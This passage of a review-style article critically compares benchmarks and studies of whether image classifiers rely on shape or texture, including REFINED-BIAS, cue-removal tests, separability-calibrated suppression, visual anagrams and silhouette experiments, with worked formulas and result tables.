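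A high DiST score doesn't necessarily show sensitivity to global shape, because the intact image is also the only real photograph among the three, and a network might pick it out by detecting traces of synthesis in the other two. The stylized network's low score is harder to dismiss, but it is based on distances between features, and the network's class answers could depend on global shape in ways that those distances don't capture.

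### REFINED-BIAS: one cue at a time

Kim and colleagues propose dropping the hybrids. Their benchmark, REFINED-BIAS, uses 20 categories made from ImageNet classes. They chose ten for a distinctive shape, including clock, hourglass and iPod, and ten for a distinctive texture, including strawberry, cheetah, brain coral and dishrag. The benchmark has 6,000 pictures, 300 per category, with ten of each 300 from ImageNet and the rest from the web.

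Each test image contains only one cue, shape or texture. To make a shape image, software separates the object from its background, blurs the inside to suppress texture, and draws the remaining contours in white on black. It keeps inner contours because some objects, such as an iPod and a comic book, have similar outlines. To make a texture image, the software cuts patches of four sizes from inside the object, away from its edges, and rearranges them. Kim and colleagues then removed bad images by hand, although their main results held without this step.

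The images are much easier to recognise than the hybrids. In one study, 66 people identified shape with 99% accuracy and texture with 87% accuracy, with kappas of 0.98 and 0.80. CNNs averaged 46% for shape and 63% for texture with all 1,000 labels available.

REFINED-BIAS also replaces accuracy with the mean reciprocal rank. A network's scores put all its labels in order, and $r_i$ is the position of the correct label for image *i*. Over *N* shape images, shape sensitivity is

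$$\text{Shape-Sens} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{r_i}$$

and texture sensitivity is the same average over the texture images. Shape preference is shape sensitivity divided by the sum of the two.

Suppose there are two images of each kind. The correct label comes first and fourth for the shape images, and second and tenth for the texture images. Then

- shape sensitivity is (1/1 + 1/4) / 2 = 0.625,
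- texture sensitivity is (1/2 + 1/10) / 2 = 0.30,
- shape preference is 0.625 / (0.625 + 0.30) = 0.68.

Counting only top answers would give accuracies of 50% and 0% and a shape preference of 100%, so including near misses makes a large difference. But the measure has its own distortions. Moving the right label from first place to second lowers the score by 0.5, about as much as moving it from second to hundredth. A network that always ranks the right label second has a sensitivity of 0.5, and one that ranks it first half the time and very low otherwise has nearly the same sensitivity.

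Shape preference is still a ratio, so on its own it can mislead in the same way as the cue-conflict score. The improvement comes from also reporting sensitivity to shape and to texture.

### Which training methods raise shape preference?

To validate the benchmark, Kim and colleagues compared a ResNet-50 trained only with random cropping to 31 others trained with some additional method. They found a significant rise in shape preference for four families of methods:

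- mixed augmentation, which blends pairs of training pictures or masks parts of them,
- texture distortion, which degrades the surface detail of training pictures,
- shape augmentation, which repaints pictures or gives them conflicting textures and rewards the shape answer,
- contrastive learning, which trains the network to respond similarly to altered copies of the same picture.

Adversarial training, the fifth family, had no significant effect. On the original cue-conflict images, only texture distortion among the four families above significantly raised the score. Mixed augmentation moved it significantly towards *texture*.

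The sensitivities show that similar preferences can have different causes. The table lists one network from each family and its preference, calculated from the two sensitivities.

| Training of ResNet-50 | Shape sensitivity | Texture sensitivity | Shape preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random cropping only | 0.563 | 0.568 | 0.50 |
| Mixed augmentation (recipe C1) | 0.853 | 0.678 | 0.56 |
| Texture distortion (PRIME) | 0.800 | 0.529 | 0.60 |
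| Shape augmentation (ImageNet and Stylized-ImageNet) | 0.725 | 0.514 | 0.59 |
| Contrastive learning (SimCLR v2) | 0.587 | 0.430 | 0.58 |

Mixed augmentation made the network better with both cues. SimCLR barely improved on shape and got considerably worse on texture, so its higher shape preference comes mostly from the decline on texture. This difference matters for anyone who wants networks that are better at shape, but it isn't visible in the preference column.

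The validation is less convincing than the p-values make it look. Kim and colleagues decided beforehand that the four families should raise shape preference and that adversarial training should not, and then judged each benchmark by whether its results matched these expectations. The images of Tartaglini and colleagues and the suppression test of Burgert and colleagues both failed this standard. But the standard assumes the effects of training, which a benchmark is meant to measure. Two of the families also contain only three networks each.

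### Do single-cue images measure preference?

Kim and colleagues maintain that REFINED-BIAS still measures cue preference, and more precisely than before. Their human data give a good reason to doubt this. People recognised 99% of the shape images and 87% of the texture images. The same ratio applied to these accuracies gives a shape preference of 53%, close to neutral, yet people choose shape almost every time when shape and texture conflict. Even allowing for textures that were hard to see in the hybrids, the ability to use two cues about equally well is a poor guide to which one people follow when the cues conflict.

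REFINED-BIAS is better described as a test of cue sensitivity. It can show that a network has become better at recognising contours, which the cue-conflict score can't. Its comparison between contours and textures is less reliable because white lines on black look nothing like ImageNet photographs. Poor performance on unfamiliar kinds of image led Geirhos and colleagues to build conflict images. A training method that makes a network more tolerant of unusual images could raise its measured shape sensitivity without changing how it uses shape in photographs.

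The choice of categories also affects the result. Shape sensitivity is measured on clocks and hourglasses, and texture sensitivity on strawberries and coral, so a network that happens to be good at recognizing clocks will seem to prefer shape. Kim and colleagues chose these categories because one cue clearly identifies each of them. When they tested more ambiguous categories, none of the four families showed a significant change in preference, but adversarial training did. They conclude that a reliable test needs distinctive categories. That may be right, but it limits their findings about training to objects that shape or texture clearly identifies, and many ordinary objects have no such cue.

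## Reliance in ordinary recognition: removing one cue at a time

A network's answers to hybrids don't tell us whether it needs shape or texture to recognize an ordinary photograph, where both cues point to the same class. Suppose a network adds up points for each class, and texture always gives its class 3 points while shape gives its class 2. A cat with elephant skin gets 3 points for "elephant" and 2 for "cat", so the network answers "elephant", and it follows texture on every other hybrid too. An ordinary cat gets 5 points for "cat". If we smooth away the fur, "cat" still gets 2 points and no other class gets any. The network therefore has a shape-bias score of 0% even though it can recognize objects without their texture.

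When texture and shape conflict, a network can also favor texture simply because it covers so much of the image. Tartaglini and colleagues' results with masked backgrounds suggested this, and *Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers* (2022) reports that ResNet-50's preference for texture rises linearly as the textured background is restored.

Researchers measure reliance by removing one kind of information from ordinary images and recording how far accuracy falls. In *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran this test and a conflict test on the same pictures. They blended an artificial texture into each photograph from CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes, and varied how often the texture matched the object's class during training. They kept the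 image networks fixed and trained only a simple classifier on the networks' features for these pictures. The table gives averages over seven sets of features.

| How often texture matched the class in training | Accuracy when cues agree | Conflict: object's class | Conflict: texture's class | Accuracy with texture removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (chance) | 57.9% | 56.9% | 4.9% | 65.9% |
| 50% | 84.0% | 50.8% | 18.3% | 65.7% |
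| 75% | 91.3% | 44.9% | 29.3% | 62.7% |
| 100% | 100.0% | 11.4% | 85.5% | 35.6% |

In the 50% row, the classifiers prefer the object but still rely on texture. When the two cues conflict and the classifiers follow one of them, they follow the object nearly three quarters of the time, yet removing the texture lowers their accuracy by 18 points. Without the texture they do as well as the classifiers for which texture was useless (65.7% against 65.9%), so they had been using it as an extra cue, not to make up for poor object recognition. The classifiers in the 100% row never learned to use the object properly, which becomes clear when the texture is removed. A fall in accuracy can therefore mean either that a network has lost a useful extra cue or that it has little else to use.

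### Shuffled tiles and smoothed surfaces

Burgert and colleagues applied the removal test to people and to 12 networks. They collected 800 ImageNet photographs, 50 for each of the 16 categories used in the conflict experiment, and made four altered versions of each:

- To remove global shape, they cut the picture into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffled the tiles. Each tile is about 75 pixels wide, enough to hold an eye or a small wheel.
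- To remove local shape, they did the same with a 6 × 6 grid. These tiles are about 37 pixels wide, so the cuts run through many of the parts as well.
- To remove texture, they used a bilateral filter, which replaces each pixel with an average of its neighbours and gives more weight to neighbours of similar colour. Fur turns into a smooth patch, while a dark outline against a bright sky stays fairly sharp.
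- To remove colour, they converted the picture to greyscale.

Each of the 20 participants saw only one version of a given photograph, for 200 milliseconds, followed by a noise mask. They then chose one of 16 category names or clicked "not clear". About every 100 trials, a message told them to click a wrong answer for the next picture, to check that they were paying attention.

The results below are retained accuracies, or accuracy on the altered pictures divided by accuracy on the intact ones. The "standard" ResNet-50 had only basic training, while the "modern recipe" version is the same architecture trained for longer and with much more heavily altered pictures. CLIP is a vision transformer that learned to match photographs with their captions.

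| | Global shape removed | Local shape removed | Texture removed | Colour removed | Accuracy on intact pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.965 | 0.763 | 0.979 | 0.999 | 0.969 |
| ResNet-50, standard | 0.832 | 0.276 | 0.795 | 0.924 | 0.954 |
| ResNet-50, modern recipe | 0.943 | 0.618 | 0.867 | 0.948 | 0.931 |
| ConvNeXt | 0.938 | 0.606 | 0.910 | 0.961 | 0.934 |
| ConvNeXt V2 | 0.949 | 0.647 | 0.925 | 0.969 | 0.940 |
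| EfficientNet | 0.870 | 0.240 | 0.892 | 0.987 | 0.856 |
| EfficientNetV2 | 0.926 | 0.423 | 0.897 | 0.957 | 0.932 |
| MobileNetV3 | 0.795 | 0.217 | 0.761 | 0.859 | 0.881 |
| ConvMixer | 0.920 | 0.437 | 0.815 | 0.891 | 0.874 |
| ViT | 0.930 | 0.636 | 0.921 | 0.977 | 0.929 |
| DeiT (transformer) | 0.938 | 0.730 | 0.926 | 0.969 | 0.932 |
| Swin (transformer) | 0.924 | 0.713 | 0.906 | 0.941 | 0.945 |
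| CLIP (transformer) | 0.959 | 0.758 | 0.949 | 0.984 | 0.936 |

The standard ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy without texture but only 28% without local shape. It classified 26.3% of the 6 × 6 shuffles correctly (0.276 × 0.954), or about 211 of the 800, compared with 73.9% for people (0.763 × 0.969). Removing local shape also hurt people's accuracy more than removing any other cue, but much less than it hurt the network's.

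The modern training recipe raised ResNet-50's figure for local shape from 28% to 62%, which shows that its architecture doesn't determine how much it depends on small contours. But EfficientNet, MobileNetV3 and ConvMixer all stayed below 45% despite good training. The ViT was close to the modern ResNet-50, and CLIP was the closest to people on every cue except colour, where EfficientNet was slightly closer.

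The gap between people and networks partly depends on a scoring rule. A network was marked correct only if it gave the right category a probability above 0.5, a requirement that didn't apply to people. Burgert and colleagues also scored the networks by their highest-scoring answer, and they call the two sets of results nearly identical because the order of the cues didn't change. But the standard ResNet-50's retained accuracy on local shape rose to 36%, and that of ConvNeXt V2, the best CNN, rose from 65% to 75%, almost level with people's 76%.

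### What else the operations change

Shuffling tiles also adds straight edges that weren't in the original photograph. As a control, Burgert and colleagues copied just the tile borders of a shuffled picture onto the intact one. With an 8 × 8 grid, the standard ResNet-50 retained 54% of its accuracy with the borders alone and 7% after shuffling. With a 4 × 4 grid, the figures were 81% and 55%. They conclude that the borders can't explain the whole effect, which seems right for this network. But with the 4 × 4 grid, the modern ResNet-50 retained 87% with the borders alone and only slightly less, 84%, after shuffling. The borders also interrupt some contours, so the control doesn't cleanly separate the effect of adding edges from the effect of rearranging the picture.

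The modern recipe may have helped for an unrelated reason. Some of its training pictures have rectangles erased or replaced with pieces of other pictures, so the network had already learned to cope with something like tile borders. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that such similarities could affect their pretrained networks' results.

The choice of photographs also affects the results, because the 800 pictures are mostly the ones that an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 classified most confidently. Such pictures probably contain several strong cues, so the network can more easily do without any one of them. When the researchers tested a ResNet-50 on all 1,000 ImageNet classes, the average retained accuracy was 62% without texture and 24% without local shape. Texture thus matters more when the task includes telling one breed of dog from another, but removing local shape still reduced accuracy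 more than removing texture did in 88% of classes. Unsurprisingly, corn, zebra, guacamole and stone wall were among the classes that depended unusually little on local shape, and bath towel and stingray were among those that depended unusually heavily on texture.

A more serious problem is that the operations differ in strength. Burgert and colleagues scored how much of each cue remained after the operation meant to remove it. The texture score combines the variation within small windows with the amount of fine detail, and the shape score combines two measures of how well the edges match those of the original. A 6 × 6 shuffle left 18% of the shape score, while bilateral filtering left 52% of the texture score. A network that retains 80% of its accuracy after bilateral filtering could therefore still be relying on texture, since about half of it remains by this measure.

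### Medical and satellite images

The project began as an attempt to compare models of everyday photographs with models of satellite images, according to *New Study Challenges Long-Held Assumption About How AI “Sees” Images*, an announcement from BIFOLD, the group's research institute. Conflict images exist only for everyday objects, but removal tests work on both kinds of image because they don't require combining one object's shape with another's texture.

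Burgert and colleagues trained ResNet-50 from scratch on five medical and five satellite or aerial datasets, with only random crops and flips as augmentation. To compare datasets with different numbers of classes, they rescaled accuracy so that random guessing scores 0 and accuracy on intact images is 1.

Removing colour substantially reduced performance on most of the medical datasets, as we might expect for stained tissue and skin lesions, but it did not affect the chest X-rays, which have no colour. Removing texture reduced performance moderately on tissue slides and blood cells but little on retinas and skin. It caused large losses on all the satellite datasets, where many classes, such as fields and residential areas, look like textures from above. Removing colour also reduced performance on the satellite datasets. Shuffling tiles reduced performance less than it did with everyday photographs.

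The architecture and basic training procedure were the same throughout, so the data must account for much of the difference. In the satellite results, starting from ImageNet weights reduced the damage from removing texture or colour by up to 20% and increased the damage from removing shape by up to 7%.

### Matching the damage

In *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026) argue that these losses can't be compared across cues. Accuracy falls further when a network depends more on a cue, but also when the operation destroys more of the information that distinguishes the classes. The scores that Burgert and colleagues used to check their operations don't solve this problem, because shifting an image five pixels sideways sharply lowers its shape score even though it obviously still shows the same thing.

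Their remedy is the Semantic Degradation Index (SDI), which estimates how much harder the categories are to tell apart after an operation. The calculation starts with wavelet features, which are not learned by a network. These measure how strongly each picture varies at different scales and orientations within 21 overlapping regions (the whole picture, its quarters and its sixteenths). Linear discriminant analysis then finds up to 15 directions in which the clean pictures of the 16 categories differ most relative to the spread within each category. These directions stay fixed, and each altered picture gets a position $z_i$ along them.

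Let $\mu_k$ be the average position of the $n_k$ pictures in category *k*, and $\mu$ the average of all pictures. The spread between categories and the spread within them are

$$S_B = \sum_k n_k \lVert \mu_k - \mu \rVert^2, \qquad S_W = \sum_k \sum_{i \in k} \lVert z_i - \mu_k \rVert^2$$

Separability is their ratio, $J = S_B / (S_W + \epsilon)$, where $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. It is high when the categories form tight, distant clusters. The index is the share of the original separability that an operation destroys:

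$$\text{SDI} = 1 - \frac{J_{\text{altered}}}{J_{\text{clean}}}$$

Suppose the clean pictures have $S_B = 200$ and $S_W = 100$, so separability is 2.0. Blurring pulls the clusters together and spreads out the pictures within them, giving $S_B = 150$ and $S_W = 125$. Separability drops to 1.2, and the SDI is 1 − 1.2/2.0 = 0.4. If some setting of a shape-removing operation also has an SDI of 0.4, we can compare a network's accuracy on the blurred pictures with its accuracy on the pictures altered by that operation.

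Jiang and colleagues did this on an 800-picture set built like the earlier one. They removed texture with Gaussian blur, which averages neighbouring pixels regardless of colour. To disrupt shape, they replaced tile shuffling with grid distortion, which shifts the points of a grid and bends the picture smoothly between them, so it creates no tile borders. They applied both at many strengths. At similar SDI values, all five CNNs they tested retained less accuracy under blur than under distortion, which suggests that these networks rely more on texture than on shape.

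### How far the reply goes

Matching may not have caused the result to reverse. Before matching anything, Jiang and colleagues tried each operation at one fixed strength, which gave the retained accuracies below.

| | Blur | Distortion | Greyscale |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 64.1% | 72.3% | 87.6% |
| ConvNeXt | 64.4% | 74.5% | 89.8% |
| EfficientNet | 75.5% | 72.7% | 94.1% |
| InceptionV3 | 66.5% | 70.0% | 90.4% |
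| MobileNetV4 | 71.0% | 72.1% | 95.4% |
| Swin-B (transformer) | 79.5% | 84.2% | 96.9% |
| BEiTv2 (transformer) | 86.6% | 87.2% | 98.8% |
| DeiT3 (transformer) | 93.5% | 85.3% | 99.1% |
| ViT | 73.1% | 78.4% | 90.3% |
| CLIP (transformer) | 85.2% | 85.9% | 95.1% |

Four of the five CNNs already lost more from blur. Much of the disagreement with Burgert and colleagues therefore seems to come from the switch from shuffling to bending. On the edge-based measures, this distortion is at least roughly as destructive as a 6 × 6 shuffle, but ResNet-50 kept 72% of its accuracy under distortion, while the standard ResNet-50 kept 28% under shuffling. The two networks and scoring rules may differ, but hardly enough to explain so large a gap. Distortion probably spares much of the local shape that shuffling cuts up, since a bent contour is still a contour and a dog's eye is still recognisable when stretched.

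Blur removes more than texture. At the fixed strength, it cut one of the two edge measures to 57% of its original value, so some of the loss in performance may come from weakened contours. A network may also do badly on blurred images just because it saw few of them in training.

The index itself may also be unreliable. Its wavelet features record where in the picture each pattern occurs, so shifting an eye changes them even though the eye is intact. If the SDI therefore overstates the damage from distortion, networks will look unusually tolerant of distortion at any given SDI, which would favour Jiang and colleagues' conclusion. Three other formulas for separability gave broadly similar trends, but changing the formula wouldn't correct features that are too sensitive to position.

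The number of features is also a concern, because the method keeps up to 512 dimensions from only 800 pictures and measures the clean separability on those same pictures. With so many dimensions, it can separate the categories partly by accidental details of those photographs, and almost any change to the pictures will then lower the score. Jiang and colleagues limit their conclusion to the operations, models, pictures and features they used.

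These problems affect their comparison between architectures less, because it applies the same operation to both. The transformers retained more accuracy than the CNNs across most levels of blur and under strong distortion. Jiang and colleagues also used each network's features to predict brain activity, recorded by fMRI while eight people looked at photographs. Blurring or distorting the network's copy of a photograph made the predictions worse, but less so for the transformers.

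### Both tests on squares and circles

In *CNNs Don't See Shape*, a position paper for the machine learning conference ICML, Kayyam (2026) blames the disagreement in the literature mostly on flawed images. Kayyam ran both kinds of test on very simple images. Each of the 5,000 training pictures is 28 pixels wide and contains either a striped square or a dotted circle of random size and position, so a network can learn the task from either shape or texture. The texture appears only inside the object, so it gets no advantage from covering the background.

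Kayyam trained each network ten times and tested it on pictures with matching shape and texture, with the cues swapped, with shape alone, and with texture filling the whole picture. Accuracy was near perfect when the cues matched but collapsed when they conflicted, because the networks answered according to texture. The networks also did better with texture alone than with shape alone, so both the conflict test and the single-cue test showed more reliance on texture. Versions of the experiment with handwritten digits and pictures of clothing gave similar results.

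This shows that the tests can agree, but the setting makes agreement likely. With only two cues in a picture, removing one is the same as showing the other alone, whereas a photograph also contains colour, background and several kinds of shape. The texture-only pictures also contain more texture than any training picture, which may have made that condition easier. Both cues were also perfectly reliable in training, which strengthens a preference for texture. In experiments by Park and colleagues, networks followed texture in more conflicts the more reliably it predicted the class. Even when the texture matched the class only half the time, whole networks trained on the CIFAR-10 pictures followed the texture in 56% of conflicts and the object in 15%.

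Kayyam also tested a CNN that keeps most of its units inactive for any one picture. This network relied more on shape for the squares and circles, but not for the digits or clothing. Kayyam attributes texture bias to the architecture of CNNs. However, when Park and colleagues trained small networks on four shapes with highly predictive textures, their transformer classified by texture in 94% of the cases where shape and texture conflicted, and their CNN did so in 88%.

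### What "not biased towards texture" can mean

If "biased" refers to preference, Burgert and colleagues' title claims more than their results show. They didn't rerun the conflict experiment, and their results don't change which cue the networks favor in it.

Whether the title holds as a claim about reliance depends on what texture is compared with. The evidence that CNNs depend more on local shape than on texture is fairly strong for the standard ResNet-50 on everyday photographs, even allowing for tile borders and unequal damage. But in the table of retained accuracies, 11 of the 12 networks lost slightly more from smoothing the texture than from the 3 × 3 shuffle, which disrupts global shape, even though smoothing left about half the texture score intact. People lost more from the shuffle. The texture hypothesis, as Geirhos and colleagues stated it, compares texture with *global* shape,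 and these results, if anything, support it. They also fit the result of Jiang and colleagues, if distortion mainly disturbs the overall layout.

Even the finding about local shape depends on how texture is defined. The 6 × 6 shuffle cuts the image into 37-pixel tiles, which can hold a patch of fur but may split a leopard's rosettes or a row of keys. If texture includes patterns that repeat at this larger scale, the shuffle damages texture too. The check on the operations would not detect this damage, because it covers only fine detail and windows 11 pixels wide.

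The claim is best supported when it means that texture bias is not built into CNNs. Burgert and colleagues often say that CNNs are not "inherently texture-biased", and their satellite results support this wording better than the shorter title. A ResNet-50 relies heavily on texture when it learns to recognise farmland, but much less when it learns to recognise cats and cars.

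## Global shape and local shape: whether networks see the whole object

A network that recognizes a bicycle from its silhouette is using shape, but perhaps only local shape, such as the curve of a tyre and the hook of a handlebar. It might then still classify the image as a bicycle if the handlebar hung below the wheels. Burgert and colleagues' experiments with shuffled photographs suggest that standard CNNs depend mostly on such local pieces. Psychologists call sensitivity to the arrangement of an object's parts configural or holistic processing.

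An experimenter can test whether a network uses global shape by rearranging an object's parts, or by keeping their arrangement and changing everything else. If the network still names the object after its parts have moved, it didn't need the arrangement. Failure on a picture that keeps only the arrangement is harder to interpret, because the network may be insensitive to global shape or may have seen no such pictures in training.

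### Figurines, outlines and silhouettes

*Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape* describes tests of both kinds on AlexNet and VGG-19, trained on ImageNet. Baker, Lu and colleagues began with pictures that keep an object's shape but lack its usual surface. People named the objects easily. The table shows how often VGG-19, the better of the two networks, gave the label that matched the shape.

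| Pictures | Number | Top answer | Among top five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silhouettes filled with another object's texture | 40 | 5 | 8 |
| Photographs of glass figurines | 20 | 0 | 2 |
| Outline drawings | 40 | 0 | 2 |
| Black silhouettes on white | 40 | 12 | 20 |

The filled silhouettes included a teapot with the surface of a golf ball and a camel with zebra stripes. The texture's label came first for only 4 of the 40 pictures and the shape's label for 5, while most answers matched neither. *Configural relations in humans and deep convolutional neural networks*, a 2023 follow-up by the same group, overstates this result by summarising it as networks classifying by texture.

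VGG-19 gave the shape's label a higher probability than the texture's label for 14 of 20 man-made objects but only 3 of 20 animals. Baker and colleagues suggest that local contours explain the difference. A hammer's claw distinguishes it from other tools with handles, while many animals have similar contours up close and differ mainly in their proportions.

The failures on figurines and outlines are weak evidence about global shape. VGG-19's top five answers included "envelope" for 19 of the 40 outline drawings, probably because thin black lines on white resemble writing on an envelope. When Baker and colleagues recoloured the silhouettes without changing their contours, the number of correct answers in the top five fell from 20 to 7 for white shapes on black and to 9 for red shapes on white. They acknowledge the general difficulty, which they call the "latency problem": a network may have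 usable information about shape that other cues overshadow.

### Rearranging the parts

Their last experiment avoids this problem better. They took six silhouettes that VGG-19 had recognised (a camel, a hammer, a microphone, a warplane, a shirt and a violin) and moved the parts around while keeping most of the local edges. The network's top five labels still included the right one for every silhouette except the shirt, for which it gave "sweatshirt" instead.

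The network still recognised a scrambled camel silhouette, which is at least as strange as an intact one, so unfamiliarity can't explain this result. The right label's probability was on average 2.26 times higher for the intact silhouettes, so the arrangement of the parts may have mattered a little, but the cuts also damaged some local edges.

Ten people who saw each picture for one second named 23% of the scrambled objects, compared with 97% of intact silhouettes. With unlimited time they named 37% of the scrambled ones. VGG-19 was allowed five guesses and people only one, so the scoring exaggerates the contrast between them. One participant described the scrambled violin as pieces of a broken guitar, which suggests that people sometimes recognised the parts but would not give the jumble an object's name.

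Baker and colleagues also did the reverse, giving the same six silhouettes jagged, sawtooth edges that left the overall shape intact. Ten other people named 92% of these after one second, but VGG-19's top five labels never included the right one. It often answered with curly-haired dogs such as poodles, which suggests that the jagged edges supplied a misleading local cue. The failure therefore doesn't show that the network had no information about the whole shape.

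The paper's claim that CNNs "have no access to global object shapes" is too strong for evidence from six silhouettes and one network. The scrambling result supports the narrower claim that VGG-19 can often recognise a silhouette when its parts are not in their normal arrangement.

Baker and Elder (2022), in *Deep learning models fail to capture the configural nature of human shape*, ran a similar test on a dataset of animal silhouettes. They cut each animal in two along a horizontal line, flipped the lower half left to right and rejoined the halves. They call the results "Frankensteins". A bear, for example, ends up with its front legs under its rump, but its contour is the same except at the join.

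AZoLifeSciences' *DCNNs are insensitive to object configuration* (2022) reports that people were sensitive to the change and the networks were not. Changes to training and architecture meant to make the networks more brain-like didn't produce configural processing either, and no network accurately predicted people's answers from trial to trial. The intact silhouettes are a good control because both versions are black shapes on a plain background, so any general difficulty with silhouettes should affect a network's response to both.

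Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025) point out in *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* that the cut does little to a roughly symmetrical shape, and that black silhouettes can hide subtle differences in configuration. But the objection about symmetry applies to people as well, and people noticed the change.

### The same patches in two objects

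Doshi and colleagues built a test from visual anagrams, pairs of pictures made from the same 16 square patches in different orders. For example, the patches form a wolf in one order and an elephant in the other. A network that detects only which patches are present can't tell the two apart.

They made the pairs with a diffusion model, an image generator that starts from random noise and removes it in small steps to match a written description. At each step, the model estimated the noise twice, once with the patches in the first order and once with them in the second. The researchers rearranged the second estimate into the first order, added the two estimates and used the sum to update the picture. After many steps, the same patches looked like one animal or object in the first order and another in the second. In the descriptions, the researchers requested a painting with a simple black texture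 on a grey background, so that surface and colour would give few clues to the animal or object.

The Configural Shape Score (CSS) counts a pair only if the network names both pictures correctly. For *N* pairs, with pictures $x_i^{(1)}$ and $x_i^{(2)}$ and correct labels $y_i^{(1)}$ and $y_i^{(2)}$,

$$\text{CSS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\left[f(x_i^{(1)}) = y_i^{(1)} \text{ and } f(x_i^{(2)}) = y_i^{(2)}\right]$$

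where *f* is the network's answer and the bracket counts as 1 if both conditions hold and 0 otherwise. There are nine categories, so independent guesses get both pictures right 1 time in 81, or about 1.2%. A network that ignores the arrangement gives both pictures the same label. It could be right about half of all the pictures and still have a CSS of 0.

Doshi and colleagues tested 86 trained models. The best were vision transformers with one of two kinds of training: DINOv2, which learned from images without labels, and models such as SigLIP and EVA-CLIP, which learned to match images with text. The highest scores approached those of people. Scores differed widely even among models with similar accuracy on ImageNet:

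| Model | ImageNet accuracy | CSS |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16, trained on class labels | 76.4% | 23.6% |
| SigLIP ViT-B/16, trained on images with text | 75.0% | 77.8% |
| DINOv2-B/14, trained without labels | 84.1% | 61.1% |

These scores correspond to 17, 56 and 44 correct pairs out of 72, the number of ordered pairs that nine different categories allow. With so few pairs, a gap of a few percentage points between two models could easily be due to chance, but the gap between the first two rows is far too large for that.

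It also complicates Kayyam's argument that CNNs are weak because of their architecture and that new architectures should integrate the whole image. The top models are transformers, but so is the ViT that recognised both objects in fewer than a quarter of the pairs. Attention makes long-range comparisons possible, and DINOv2 seems to rely on them, since its CSS fell sharply when Doshi and colleagues let patches in its middle layers attend only to close neighbours.

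The CSS also differs from the shape-bias score. Training on stylized pictures raised CNNs' shape bias but had little or no effect on their CSS. Adversarial training and top-k pruning, which passes on only the most active units in each layer, had the same result. In adversarial training, shape bias rose with the strength of the attacks. These methods seem to make networks less dependent on texture without making them more sensitive to arrangement, which fits the stylized network's poor result in Wen and colleagues' odd-one-out test.

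Across all the models, the shape-bias score and CSS had a correlation of 0.64, so one accounts for about 41% of the variation in the other. A high shape-bias score is therefore some reason to expect a high CSS when comparing very different models, but it doesn't reliably show whether a particular training method has improved a network's use of the object's overall shape.

A high CSS is hard to reach without using the arrangement of the patches, but two other cues might help a network. First, moving the patches creates new contours where they meet, and a network might recognise these local details. Doshi and colleagues checked this with BagNet, a CNN whose units each receive input from only a small area. Some of those areas straddle the seams, yet BagNet stayed near chance. Second, cropping the pictures from 256 to 224 pixels before the test trims 16 pixels from the outer patches, so the two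 pictures no longer contain exactly the same material. BagNet's near-chance score suggests that this doesn't matter much either, although BagNet might do badly on such paintings for other reasons.

A low CSS is more ambiguous. Black paint on grey looks unlike most training photographs, and a network that can't handle the style will fail even if it is sensitive to arrangement. Accuracy on single pictures would help separate these cases. A network that correctly classifies one picture in most pairs but rarely both can handle the style but isn't sensitive to the arrangement, while one that gets neither right may be failing only because of the style.

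### Crosses and broken outlines

In a much larger comparison, people clearly outperformed networks on global shape. Mugihiko Kato, Biyu He and colleagues at New York University published it in *iScience* in 2026. dpa-AFX's *KI hat gravierende Schwächen beim Erkennen von Formen* reports that they compared people with more than 200 networks on altered versions of 240 images from 48 everyday categories. Some versions were black silhouettes. Others showed a texture, such as fur, without an outline. Others filled the picture with many small copies of the object, which kept its inner details but removed the usual outline.

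None of the networks reproduced the human pattern of successes and failures across all the conditions. They consistently did worse than people when only the silhouette was available. Models trained on both images and text came closer to people overall, but lost this advantage when the global shape was disrupted or had to be judged alone. This is less encouraging than the anagram results, where such models were among the best. However, an anagram contains painted parts, such as eyes and legs, whose arrangement a network can use, while a silhouette has only its contour.

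In a follow-up experiment, the researchers filled the outlines of objects and animals with small crosses. People could still name them, but most networks failed. Deutschlandfunk (2026) reports that the networks labelled cats and butterflies as crossword puzzles, window screens or chain mail, which are all ImageNet classes with a surface of small repeated marks. The crosses therefore removed the normal surface and also added evidence for a different class, much as elephant skin does on a cat. The errors show that the surface cue prevailed, but the networks may still have had information about the cat's outline.

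The silhouette results don't have this problem, but they have an older one, which is that black shapes are unfamiliar to the networks. Comparing a plain silhouette with the same silhouette filled with crosses would isolate the effect of the crosses. Finding out whether a network can use the outline at all would require training it on silhouettes of some objects and testing it on silhouettes of others.

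Broken outlines pose a related problem, because each fragment shows little of the object until the viewer connects it with the others. *Contour integration in humans and CNNs* (Herzog, Lonnqvist and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which 50 people and 1,038 networks identified fragmented objects from 12 categories, such as bananas and shovels. *Contour Integration Underlies Human-Like Vision* reports that people remained highly accurate even when the outlines were very fragmented, while most models were near chance in many conditions. Here too, the models may have failed because the style of the pictures was unfamiliar, because they could not join the fragments, or both.

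### Shading, viewpoint and retraining

Silhouettes also leave out some of the shape information in photographs, such as the shading and inner contours that show an elephant's ear standing out from its head. A network might do badly on textured silhouettes partly because this information is missing.

In *Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently*, Cutler, Baumel and colleagues (2026) tested this with computer models of 100 objects, ten from each of ten categories. They rendered each model with a white surface from 12 directions and combined every image with 100 textures. One set of 120,000 images kept the shading and the shadows that parts of the object cast on each other. A matching set kept only the object's outline, filled with the same textures. Because the models were white, no trace of the objects' normal surfaces remained, unlike in the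 style-transfer hybrids, where a cat's eyes may still be visible under the elephant skin.

The study tested a ViT, a Swin transformer and three versions of ResNet-50: one with standard training, one trained partly on stylized pictures and one trained on blurred pictures. It also tested 125 students, who named the shape in one block of trials and the texture in another.

| | Shape, outline only | Shape, with shading | Texture, outline only | Texture, with shading |
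|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 87% | 92% | 56% | 58% |
| Networks (average) | 35% | 46% | 27% | 19% |

The comparison is a little unfair to the networks, which gave one answer per picture and were not instructed to name the shape. But even if we counted every texture answer on the bare outlines as a correct shape answer, the networks would average 62%, compared with 87% for people.

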